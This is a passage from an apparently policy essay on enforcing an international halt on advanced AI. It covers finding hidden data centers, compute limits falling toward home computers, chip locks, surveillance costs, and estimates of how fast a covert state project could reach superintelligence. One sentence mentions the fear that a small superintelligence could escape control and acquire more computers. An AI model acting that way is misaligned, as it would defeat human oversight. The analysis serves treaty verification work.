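The power figures are based on Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser's *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), which puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at 70 megawatts for the chips alone and about 150 megawatts with servers and networking. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 20–40% for cooling and other overhead at peak, and gives a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including the building. The floor space figures are scaled from Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10,000 H100s fit in roughly 2,000 square meters.

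Interruptions matter because someone has to fix the hardware. Meta's Llama 3 training run used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to Teague and colleagues. The table is based on the assumption that interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips.

The headcounts are the roughest figures. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs a few thousand construction workers and about two years to build. That site is several times larger than the biggest facility in the table. At the small end, one person could run 16 chips, which together use about as much power as 25 households.

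### What satellites can find

Public researchers have become good at finding very large data centers. In satellite images, cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories. Analysts can identify most of these features in images where each pixel covers 50 centimeters, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Repeated images also show construction, which is hard to conceal.

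As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its data-center hub covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The hub lists 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten put its coverage at 15% using the hub's 2025 data, so the share has roughly tripled.

Public lists cover smaller data centers poorly. Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power. The Federation of American Scientists mostly limited its study to sites of at least 50–100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and lack clear visual signs. A 100-megawatt site could hold around 50,000 H100s, so public lists can miss even a very large data center.

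The 46% figure is a poor guide to how many hidden facilities a government could find. Epoch AI chooses to focus on the largest and newest sites, and intelligence agencies have far greater resources. But the owners of the listed sites were not trying to hide them, and a covert project would not provide the kind of leads Epoch AI usually relies on. Epoch AI usually learns of a data center from news reports, company announcements or permits, and then looks for it in satellite images. For example, it found several Amazon buildings in Mississippi after reading that they were in Madison County.

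Without a lead, investigators would have to search whole countries. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Even at the lowest price, one set of images covering China would cost about $144 million. A government could afford that, but it would still have to recognize the facility in the images.

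Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test of a classifier built by Joshua Clymer. It recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts.

Cooling equipment probably explains much of the difference. A site with 10,000 H100s usually needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a 2,000-square-meter building. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,000 square meters have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

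From this, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that investigators could find most undisguised facilities with at least about 10,000 H100s, and that smaller ones are much harder to find. They acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single analysis. Some larger facilities are also hard to identify. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips.

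Infrared satellites can also detect sites that stay at nearly the same temperature day and night, as a data center may because its chips run around the clock. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellites can tell AI data centers from other data centers.

### Hiding a large facility

An owner who wants to hide 100,000 chips also has to hide their heat, power supply and construction. Teague and colleagues studied putting the chips under the sea, where cold water would cool them. They found that currents as slow as 0.17 meters per second could keep surface warming within natural variation. Underwater microphones might pick up the transformers' hum, but only within about 5 to 20 kilometers, and ships and wind farms make similar sounds.

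The bigger difficulties are building and maintaining the site. Only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site would need. Satellites can track those ships. Technicians would also have to replace parts under water, or the site would need enough spare equipment to keep running despite constant failures.

Teague and colleagues therefore consider an underwater site less likely than a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. Those sites would be much easier to maintain, deliveries would look normal, and construction could pass for mining or building work. An owner could also generate electricity on site to keep the facility out of utility records.

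Vibration sensors can help investigators check a suspected underground site, but someone has to place them nearby, and the owner can dampen the vibrations. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

### Why small facilities are hard to single out

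The difficulty of finding small facilities is clearest in power records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s. Many other customers also use power steadily, including cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges. A 0.1-megawatt cluster could hide among millions of businesses in the United States alone.

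Suppose inspectors could visit 1,000 buildings a year and had only power use to guide them. If a hidden facility were one of 1,000 candidates, they would find it within the year. With 30,000 candidates, their chance of finding it in a given year would be about 3%. With a million, that chance would be 0.1%, and the facility would have a 99% chance of lasting ten years undetected. Hiring ten times as many inspectors would raise the 0.1% only to 1%.

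Other clues can shorten the list. Sales records may show who bought the chips, although Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips may have no traceable owner. Network traffic is of limited help because the heavy exchange of data during training stays inside the building. The owner can also disconnect the cluster from the internet, unless it has to train together with other sites.

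The next table shows which signals remain useful at each facility size. It draws mainly on Koopmanschap and Barten. Their smallest example has 100 chips, so the 16-chip column is an extrapolation.

| Signal | 100,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s | 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Strong, unless underground or disguised | Weak | None |
| Heat | Useful, unless underground or disguised | Weak | None |
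| Grid data | Strong, unless the site makes its own power | Weak | None |
| Purchases | Strong for new chips | Useful | Weak |
| Network traffic | Weak | Weak | None |
| Informants | Strong | Useful | Only if the owner tells someone |
| Spies | Strong | Useful if they have a lead | Weak |

Scher calls a cluster of about eight H100s "effectively undetectable". He did not study the question in detail, but his claim is reasonable because such a cluster fits in a single rack, draws about 15 kilowatts with cooling and needs only one owner. Police might still find one by luck or through a tip.

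### Finding facilities through people

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images and searches of suspicious sites as supplements, because a careful violator can get around them. To find undeclared data centers, it would rely more on tracking chips from the factory to their destruction, and on servers that block forbidden work. Neither is easy to apply to chips that people already own. That leaves whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies, all of which depend on people who know about the project.

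Many people would know about a large project, including the researchers, the officials who ordered it, construction and maintenance workers, chip and power suppliers, and finance and contract staff. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out many of the people who built and ran the data centers.

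If each of n people has a chance q of reporting the project in a year, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each person has only a 0.5% chance of reporting the project (q), the chance of at least one report is 92% with 500 people, about 10% with 20 and 1% with two. Informants therefore become less useful as a project shrinks, but unlike satellites, they don't stop working below a certain size. A single technician or supplier can reveal a facility whose heat satellites can't detect.

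Governments can also raise q without knowing where the facility is, for example by offering the rewards and asylum that Scher proposes. A reward of several million dollars could exceed the value of a small cluster, so even the owner's business partner might have a reason to report it. Baker and colleagues propose paying only after investigators confirm a report, to discourage false accusations.

An informant also needs a safe way to report. A government that suspects its own employees can watch their computers and phones. Baker and colleagues propose that relevant staff regularly visit a building secured by the inspectors, with every visit lasting equally long so that nobody can tell who reported something. Staff could also check what their employer had declared about their work. Someone who knew nothing of a violation might still notice a false declaration.

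These measures work less well against a small, loyal group. A state can choose its staff carefully, watch them and tell each person only part of the plan. Baker and colleagues are unsure how effective personnel-based methods would be against such a group. Their proposals cover projects that use thousands of chips, and they doubt these methods would be reliable for small-scale uses that need only a few people.

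Intelligence agencies have used human sources and intercepted communications to look for secret weapons programs. Scher thinks AI research would be harder to find than these programs, because chips and data centers are its only inputs that leave a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on those agencies too. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for a covert project.

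### What challenge inspections add

Inspectors can use a challenge inspection to check a tip, whether or not the site is visible from space. However, a smaller site is easier for the owner to clear out before inspectors arrive. Moving 16 chips takes one van, but moving 100,000 would be a large operation that might be visible in satellite images.

Scher would also let inspectors search files and computers, because researchers usually keep records of their ideas and experiments. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each search. That would make it harder for local officials to warn the target and for foreign governments to abuse the process.

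Inspections are intrusive, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) predicts that countries will differ in how much they will accept. A country might refuse an inspection because it has other military secrets in the building. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as presumptive evidence of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. MIRI's draft would make this difficult to use against the United States or China because it lets either country veto inspections.

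Lower limits on compute make these methods more important. If a dangerous project needs 100,000 chips, a country can look for it from orbit without anyone's permission. For a project that needs only 1,000, satellites mostly help to check buildings that investigators already suspect. Investigators have to get that initial lead from a seller, an employee or a spy, and then need access to the suspected country to follow it up. Enforcement therefore depends more on how much potential informants trust inspectors to protect them, and on how much access governments give inspectors.

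### Detection over several years

Even a modest yearly chance of discovery adds up over a long project, to 1 − (1 − p)^t after t years.

| Yearly chance of discovery | Found within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% |

Several weak detection methods can together make a strong one. Three independent methods that each have a 10% chance of finding a facility in a given year have a combined chance of 27%. In practice the methods aren't fully independent, because an owner who moves a facility underground and gives it a private power supply defeats both satellites and grid data.

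The formula also assumes that p is the same for every facility, which makes the results look too good. Suppose half of all hidden facilities are careless, with a p of 50%, and half are careful, with a p of 10%. The average p is 30%, but about 17% of the facilities would survive ten years, compared with 3% if all had a p of 30%. Nearly all the survivors would be careful ones. A falling number of discoveries could therefore mean that few facilities remain or that the remaining ones are well hidden.

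A single training run may also end long before discovery becomes more likely than not. If p is 30%, 1,000 H100s have about a 1% chance of being discovered during the 12 days they need to reach the Strict Threshold. Sixteen H100s would need two years, but their p is probably so low that the extra time hardly matters. Discovery is more likely if a project needs years of experiments, or if the search begins while the owner is still collecting chips.

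### Whether states would cheat

A government deciding whether to cheat would weigh the chance of discovery against what it could gain or lose. Call the gain from an undiscovered project G, the loss from being caught L, and the total chance of discovery P. Cheating pays if

G / L > P / (1 − P).

If P is 65%, as in the ten-year example with a p of 10%, the gain must be at least 1.9 times the loss for a violation to be worthwhile. If P is 97%, it must be about 32 times the loss. Better detection can therefore deter a government even if it would miss some facilities. But Baker and colleagues point out that a rational violator will choose the route where discovery is least likely, so P should be calculated for the best hiding place rather than the average one.

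People disagree most about the size of G. In the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project scenario, one participant argued that the US and Chinese governments might both secretly run ASI once they knew an extremely efficient algorithm for it, and that holding back while a rival could run it takes much more conviction than signing a deal. Another participant gave a 95% probability that humanity would die out within three years of such an algorithm, even if only those two governments had it. A government that believed this would gain nothing by cheating.

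The worry about secret defection is well founded. A government can support a halt because it wants its rival to stop, while believing its own scientists could build ASI safely. A full halt also makes cheating more rewarding than Plan A does, because declared developers stop advancing and even a slow covert project can overtake them. But even if the government doesn't fear the technology, some of the people working on the project may, and any of them could report it.

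Threats of attack raise L. MIRI's draft allows strikes on facilities developing ASI, and one critic of the AI Futures Project scenario describes the scenario's deal as a stalemate in which each country can destroy the other's chips if it accepts losing its own. Such a threat puts a violator's declared data centers at risk even if nobody knows where the hidden one is. But it also gives each country a reason to keep a secret reserve, since hidden chips would be worth far more after both sides destroyed the rest.

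How large a facility can be and stay hidden depends largely on how strong the evidence must be before other countries act. *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an AI Futures Project estimate that China, starting a year before a deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence". The estimate does not count the chance of later discovery, and the United States could still have suggestive but incomplete evidence, such as an unexplained gap in sales records.

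For such cases, Baker and colleagues suggest responding first with requests for clarification, then with focused investigations, temporary data center shutdowns and partial penalties. Acting on suspicion will sometimes punish a country that has done nothing wrong, but waiting for proof favors violators with small facilities, which produce the least evidence.

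## Lowering the limits until they reach ordinary computers

MIRI's draft lets the technical body lower its limits when better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous. Each reduction brings smaller facilities under the rules, and those are the hardest to find. If the reductions never stopped, the rules would eventually cover home computers.

### The ratchet

Better algorithms keep forcing the limits down, and nothing raises them again. Scher and colleagues write that if the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must watch also has to shrink threefold a year to give the same assurance. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to a single H100 in about two and a half years, and to a gaming PC one or two years after that. If a research ban slowed progress to 12% a year, the fall to a single H100 would take about 24 years.

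If a limit started with a safety margin, governments wouldn't have to lower it until better algorithms had used up that margin. But nobody knows how big the margin is, so governments couldn't tell when it was gone.

Ordinary AI regulation faces pressure to raise compute limits rather than lower them. Epoch AI points out that a fixed compute threshold, like the one in the EU's AI Act, covers more models over time, so regulators have to either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold. Raising it would defeat the purpose of a halt.

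The table shows what it takes to reach each training size in a year, at the speed MIRI assumes for violators.

| Training size | Hardware needed to reach it in a year | Approximate cost | How many exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 H100s | $1 million | At most 450,000 such sets |
| 10^23 FLOP | 3 H100s | $100,000 | At most 4.5 million such sets |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1 to 3 gaming PCs | A few thousand dollars | Millions |
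| 10^21 FLOP | A fast laptop, or a gaming PC for 1 to 4 months | A few thousand dollars or less | Millions |
| 10^20 FLOP | An ordinary laptop | Under $1,000 | Probably hundreds of millions |

The first two counts are upper limits, calculated by dividing the AI chips that the five largest owners don't have (about 14.5 million H100-equivalents) into sets of the right size. The figures for home computers are only order-of-magnitude estimates, and the last row assumes a laptop with 1/300 of an H100's speed.

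The biggest change comes between 10^23 and 10^22 FLOP, where the owners of the hardware shift from mainly organizations to private individuals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute set its Monitored Threshold at 10^22 partly so that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. If the technical body lowered that threshold a hundredfold, a gaming PC could cross it in 4 to 12 days.

### Could a laptop train superintelligence?

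In a 2026 online discussion of a proposed ban on new data centers, Adam Scholl argued that training superintelligence on a laptop is probably possible in principle. He thinks current training methods are so wasteful that controls about as light as nuclear inspections could slow AI considerably, and that humanity would be foolish not to use that opportunity. But he expects somebody to build superintelligence eventually unless governments adopt far more invasive controls, so he sees a ban mainly as a way to gain time to solve alignment.

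The human brain is the main reason to think the minimum is low. Estimates of the brain's computing speed differ by several orders of magnitude, but a middling one is 10^15 operations per second, about what MIRI assumes for an H100. Twenty years of learning at that speed would take about 6 × 10^23 operations, a little less than the Strict Threshold. So a training run that MIRI's draft would allow may be enough to produce human-level intelligence, if someone knew the right method. But a laptop with 1/300 of an H100's speed would need 6,000 years for that many operations. A laptop would be enough only if there were a far more efficient way of learning than the brain's.

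Supporters of the laptop argument think a future laptop could train superintelligence. One suggested that much of the brain's everyday work needs little computation, and that clever programming could reduce it further. The same person compared a future high-end laptop, at 10^15 operations per second, with a future AI cluster at 10^23. They argued that anyone confident that the cluster could train superintelligence would need a very detailed understanding of intelligence to be confident that the laptop couldn't. This is a good reason to avoid certainty, but it is weak evidence that a laptop would be enough.

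Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, expects a different kind of AI to replace today's. He thinks its arrival depends mainly on openly published research on small models. Once the new approach is known, he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train ASI from scratch. If he is right, limits on big clusters would do little to slow the discovery, and the computation needed could fall past several rows of the table at once, leaving no time to lower the limits gradually.

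There are also several reasons to doubt the laptop argument:

- Evolution did much of the brain's learning in advance and stored the result in the genome. A model that starts from random weights has no such help.
- Reinforcement learning on hard problems takes many expensive attempts, and there is no superintelligence whose answers a developer could copy.
- People might need large computers to discover a method that would later run on a small one.

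The first objection is weaker if the developer starts from a published model. One sceptic in the discussion found it plausible that someone could assemble existing pieces on a laptop and reach superintelligence after weeks or months of further training, which no inspector would see.

Nobody has measured the minimum compute that training requires. The example of the brain makes a figure near 10^24 FLOP plausible, but training on an ordinary laptop in a year would require a further 10,000-fold reduction, and the case for that rests mostly on intuition. Even if such an efficient method exists, people might not find it for a very long time.

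### Running a model at home is much easier than training one

Home computers already run strong models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models that fit on a single top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the most advanced AI of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost less than $2,500. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, from July 2025, scored 74% on a test of difficult science questions, seven months after OpenAI's o1 scored 75%. The real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests.

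That is still the latest figure for consumer hardware in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Its newer measurements cover downloadable models of any size, the best of which are generally too big to run on a gaming card. Epoch AI estimates that these models have lagged by an average of four months in overall capability since January 2026. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026.

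The AI models that laptops can run have also improved quickly, even without better hardware. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best model that fits on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 gigabytes of memory throughout. Between May 2024 and May 2026, that model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index rose from 10 to 47. The article calls this a 4.7-fold gain in intelligence, but ratios between scores on this index don't mean much. The later model also had to be heavily compressed to fit.

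None of these figures shows that people can train such models at home. To run a model, a computer mainly needs enough memory for the weights. At 4 bits per weight, a 32-gigabyte card can hold about 60 billion weights. Standard training takes about 16 bytes per weight, so the same card could train a model with only about 2 billion. Training also takes far longer. Qwen3-30B-A3B runs on a gaming card, but its training took 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which would take 25 years on one H100 and 75 to 250 years on a gaming PC.

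If someone published a model that is dangerous to run, people could soon have a similar one on their home computers. This is one more reason to start a halt before such a model exists. Even with an early halt, home models could improve for some time, because developers could legally train small models like Qwen3-30B-A3B with existing methods.

### What MIRI and the book's authors would leave unmonitored

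MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a limit on private chip ownership in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, a page on the book's website, suggests making it illegal for individuals to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s. Nine would cost at least $270,000, so the rule would affect few people. According to the page, some of them would lose interesting projects, but this would be a small loss compared with everyone dying because the limit was set too high.

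*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the sample treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, doubles the limit to 16 H100-equivalents, the same as in MIRI's later draft. Its notes say that 16 is probably still safe for some time. Owners could keep fewer chips than that at home or at work as long as they didn't connect them into a larger cluster, move them between sites to avoid monitoring or use them for forbidden training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to notice anyone buying enough chips to exceed the limit.

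Neither proposal would monitor laptops. However, the sample treaty's definition of an AI chip can include hardware designed for other purposes if people can effectively repurpose it for AI. Technical officials would therefore decide how to treat gaming cards. One person who worked on the text expects desktop cards sold for AI to count as AI chips, and thinks a ban on the best gaming cards would be tolerable but a ban on ordinary laptops would be very costly or impossible.

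The two drafts also differ on who could keep tighter limits in place beyond the thirty days allowed in an emergency. MIRI's version requires the United States and China to agree, while the sample treaty lets a 15-member council decide by majority vote. A majority is more likely to act in time, but it could impose controls on people whose government voted against those controls.

Both drafts rely on the research ban to keep the limits from reaching home computers. The ban specifically covers training methods designed for consumer hardware. The book's website admits that AI will not always need enormous computing power. Even if nobody trained new models, people could learn something about how intelligence works by studying the existing ones, then use it to invent more efficient algorithms.

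### Stopping progress before it reaches home computers

Another participant in the discussion with Scholl replied that governments can foresee the problem and, if dangerous training is a few years away from working on consumer machines, stop research on algorithms and the development of faster chips. This participant was about 85% confident that ending large industrial investment would be enough, because independent researchers wouldn't reach that point soon.

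A simple calculation shows why chips matter as well as algorithms. Suppose a dangerous run takes C₀ operations today, the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, and a home computer of a given price gets h times faster each year. If that computer can do H₀ operations in a year today, the run fits on it after

t = ln(C₀ / H₀) / ln(r × h)

years. A fast gaming PC can do about 10^22 operations in a year. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that the price of a given amount of computing speed falls 30% a year, which gives an h of about 1.4. For a dangerous run that takes 10^24 operations today, the results are:

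| Progress in algorithms | Chips keep improving | Chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 3.2 years | 4.2 years |
| 12% a year | 10 years | 41 years |

Freezing chips adds only a year if algorithm research continues at its old pace. If a ban slows the research to 12% a year, most of the remaining danger comes from faster computers, and freezing chips adds about three decades. The 1.4 figure for chip improvement may be too high for gaming cards, which have been improving more slowly than data-center chips.

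A freeze on chip progress intrudes less on computer owners than the other responses to the laptop argument. It applies to a few factories and design companies, and nobody has to look inside a private computer. But phones, games and scientific computing would stop benefiting from faster chips. At least one reader of Astral Codex Ten would accept that, preferring hardware from 10 or 20 years ago to a new computer with some functions locked. The ban on algorithm research intrudes much more because it limits what people may study and publish. Inspectors also can't fully verify it.

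The AI Futures Project's Plan A would delay controls on consumer hardware until they looked necessary. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan estimates that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble in secret. If production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice its current level, governments could cap total sales and let manufacturers trade permits, require that new chips be unable to train AI, or do both. Without an economic boom driven by AI, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s.

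A trigger based on production alone could come too late, so it would also have to account for better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, training the same model after five years would take only 0.02–0.04% of today's phones and computers. That is still on the order of a million machines, so training in secret would still be difficult, but the safety margin would have shrunk 243-fold even if sales had not increased.

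### Chips that run only signed code

If home computers did become powerful enough, manufacturers could build the restrictions into new chips. With code signing, an approved body attaches a digital signature to each permitted program, and the chip checks for that signature before running the program. Keep the Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, notes that most modern phones and some laptops already have hardware that accepts only approved operating systems.

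The participant who wanted to stop progress early also proposed that AI chips costing more than $1,000 run only signed code. The participant argued that game consoles and phones already work this way and that few people's lives would change. Critics answered that no law requires those locks and that people who dislike them can easily buy an open computer. A mandatory lock on every powerful chip would remove that choice. One critic conceded that the main freedoms would survive if ordinary processors stayed unrestricted.

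Deciding what to sign is a harder problem, because programmers, scientists and animators constantly write new code. If the approved body signs a general tool such as the Python programming language, people can use it to run any training program. If it refuses, they need permission for almost every new program they write. A phone maker can avoid this dilemma because most of its customers only want finished apps.

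Redesigning chips so that they can't train AI has a similar problem, because graphics and AI both rely on large numbers of multiplications and additions. Manufacturers can make a chip worse at AI without ruining it for games. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* reports that Nvidia has already limited the AI performance of some gaming cards for business reasons. But a slow chip can still train a model if better algorithms reduce the work enough.

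Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether a law could separate AI chips from ordinary ones. Some pointed out that AI chips are already highly specialized and that regulators draw arbitrary lines in many other industries. Others expected chipmakers to design products just below any limit, and officials to respond by extending the rules to more and more computers. One said that the gap between an H100 and a gaming card is clear today but may not be in a future where gaming cards can train dangerous models.

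IAPS, a think tank, also found it hard to separate data-center chips from other chips. It knew of no technical definition that chip designers couldn't get around, and advised the US government to keep classifying chips by whether they were designed or marketed for data centers. It estimated that in 2025 data-center chips would be only about three times faster than high-end gaming cards at training large models. The gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much, and Chinese workshops were already adding memory to them for AI work. If data-center chips alone had locks, people trying to avoid the rules would have good reason to buy gaming cards instead.

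Locks on new chips would also leave existing computers unrestricted for as long as they worked. Confiscating them would be far more intrusive, and Plan A doesn't propose it.

### Is this more intrusive than nuclear inspection?

Supporters of early limits on chips and research say their measures would be no more intrusive than nuclear controls. Governments inspect reactors and restrict weapons research, and accept that this makes nuclear power more expensive. Alexander compares Plan A's rules for AI chips to those for medicines such as Xanax, whose manufacturers and sellers must register and accept inspections. He guesses that chipmaking would go from being about as regulated as the average American industry to being among the most regulated 5%, and that prices would rise by perhaps a few percent.

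Those comparisons work for factories and large data centers, but less well for home computers. One critic of heavy chip controls points out that a government can control uranium without monitoring the people who use the electricity made from it, whereas AI chips are themselves useful for many purposes. The critic, who advised the US government on chip export controls, spent months looking for a way to block only the dangerous uses while protecting users' privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one.

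The medicine comparison also shows what could happen if the limits kept falling. Pharmacies record who buys controlled drugs in a database that doctors can search. A similar rule for chips would record who bought each gaming card. Alexander himself notes that enforcing drug bans led to police raids and street searches, which affected people who had nothing to do with drugs.

Some computer owners object well before that point. One reader of Astral Codex Ten runs a powerful home computer built from old server parts and opposes any restriction on what someone can run from a normal electrical outlet. Inspectors checking such a machine would have to see what it was computing, and it may also hold private messages, medical records or a journalist's notes.

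Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse centralized chips, monitored training and tracking of researchers. But they think an uncontrolled race is a bigger threat to freedom, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of superintelligence. They would keep the governments' powers narrow and transparent, and share control among countries. These safeguards are realistic for a few thousand data centers, but they would be much weaker if the powers covered hundreds of millions of homes. Far more officials would have access to private information, and outsiders could check only a tiny fraction of what they did.

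### Stopping at a limit that governments can enforce

Governments could choose the lowest limit they can enforce and plan around it, rather than keep lowering it until it covers home computers. For example, they might never go below eight or 16 H100s and accept the risk of dangerous training on smaller machines. This would leave ordinary computers alone, but it would protect people only until such training became possible. Before then, governments would need to finish the necessary alignment work or find another defense.

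A fixed limit would still slow violators and restrict the scale at which they could operate, even after better algorithms made it possible to train dangerous AI without exceeding it. Someone with 16 H100s could do in about three weeks what takes one H100 a year, and could run many more copies of the finished model. But if even a single small ASI could escape control and acquire more computers, as MIRI fears, slowing violators would not be enough.

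Repeatedly lowering the limits leads to general surveillance if ordinary computers can train something catastrophic, enough people can learn the method, and governments insist on preventing every attempt. Locked chips might reduce the surveillance needed, but authorities would still have to find older computers and people who had broken the locks. General surveillance doesn't follow if progress in algorithms and consumer chips stops while dangerous training still needs more hardware than people have at home, or if no method could ever make a home computer sufficient. Governments can also avoid it by ending the halt or accepting the remaining risk before the limits reach private homes.

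## How far a covert project could get with few chips

Hidden chips would end a halt only if their owner built something dangerous with them before investigators found them. That would take time, people who know how to train frontier models, and algorithms good enough to make up for the shortage of chips. A stolen copy of a strong model would also help.

A covert project might find it easier to train one large model than to do the research needed for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario includes a branch in which China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. If those chips were in one place and ran at the speed MIRI assumes for violators, they would reach the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 33 minutes. They would reach 10^26 FLOP, more than most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed, in a little over two days. So the project could probably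 repeat what leading companies have already done if it had their methods. To get to superintelligence, it would have to make new discoveries, and it would need chips for the experiments as well as for training.

### People, leaked algorithms and stolen models

A commenter on MIRI's post about covert projects expects peer pressure and government action, like the measures used against terrorist recruitment, to keep most of the few people with the right skills from joining an illegal group. This is a bigger obstacle for a criminal gang than for a state, which may already employ the experts it needs.

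A covert project can also use other people's discoveries. RAND, a research organization, warns that theft or leakage of algorithmic insights could save a rival years of work. One of the scenario's authors estimated how much of the legal developers' progress would leak to a covert project under Plan A, assuming that half of it comes from algorithms and data and half from the computation that goes into training models. If a is the share of algorithmic progress that leaks and w is the share that leaks through stolen model weights, the total is

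0.5 × a + 0.5 × w.

| Rules on openness | Algorithms and data (a) | Model weights (w) | Total progress leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% |
| Auditors in sealed sites publish redacted reports | 47% | 1% | 24% |
| Auditors in sealed sites reveal almost nothing | 14% | 0.1% | 7% |

These are one person's guesses, but they explain a central choice in Plan A, which aims for most progress to come from bigger training runs because a covert project can copy an algorithm but not a data center.

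### Why the estimate exceeds ten years

The AI Futures Project published its covert-project model as a supplement to the scenario on July 9, 2026. Hamamoto (2026) writes in *What Is AI 2040?* that Brendan Halstead led the modeling. The site's changelog lists updates to the supplements as late as September 23.

The model estimates how long a covert project would take to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster until they far exceed human ability. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts this at "somewhere north of a decade". A reader of the Chinese branch calculated that the project would match top human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044.

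The same reader was baffled because companies in the scenario's other branches make the same advance in about a year. If nobody slows down, they automate coding in early 2030 and have superintelligence by early 2031. The AI Futures Project replied that computing power drives progress and the covert project has very little of it. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research. The covert project's 500,000 would be 0.5% of the amount used for AI research.

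A rough calculation shows how one year could become more than ten. Tom Davidson reports in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the AI Futures Project expects ten times as much computing power to make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the same relation holds for smaller amounts, a project with K chips needs

T = T₀ × (K₀ / K)^0.7

years, where T₀ is the time that K₀ chips would take. Suppose five companies share the 100 million research chips equally, so that each has 20 million and would take one year.

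| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 41 years |
| 500,000 | 13 years |
| 1.5 million | 6 years |

This estimate is far cruder than the supplement's model. It ignores leaked algorithms, which would shorten these times, and worn-out chips, which would lengthen them. But it shows that the result is very sensitive to the size of the hidden chip stock.

### What could make it faster

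The last row of the table is a realistic case. When the AI Futures Project released the scenario, its median estimate was that China could divert 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. That is three times what the Chinese branch assumes, and it cuts the time by more than half in the rough calculation.

How far a covert project could get also depends on when the deal begins. In the scenario, it begins about a year before AI can automate coding. One author thinks covert projects would be much more worrying if governments waited until AI was already speeding up its own development, because a covert project could then start with AIs that are already capable researchers. Governments may wait that long. Hamamoto reports that Daniel Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that there was about an even chance of companies automating the whole research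 process by the end of 2028. If they did, a deal signed in 2029 would come too late to fit the model's assumptions.

The model also leaves little room for a sudden leap. A reader objected that, by a common estimate, 1.5 million H100-equivalents have more than a million times the computing speed of a human brain, so a covert project that found a brain-like way to learn might not need ten years. Somebody replied that radically better designs that work with far fewer chips than frontier projects use seem to be rare. That reply is reasonable for a ten-year deal but weaker for a halt of several decades, because a rare discovery has more time to happen.

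Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a post suggesting further research, writes that many people on the scenario team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. He thinks more work could improve the analysis considerably. Another author sees a roughly 20% chance that a covert project overtakes the legal ones during Plan A's first ten years, or comes close enough to force them to act. So "north of a decade" is a central estimate, and governments can't count on ten safe years.

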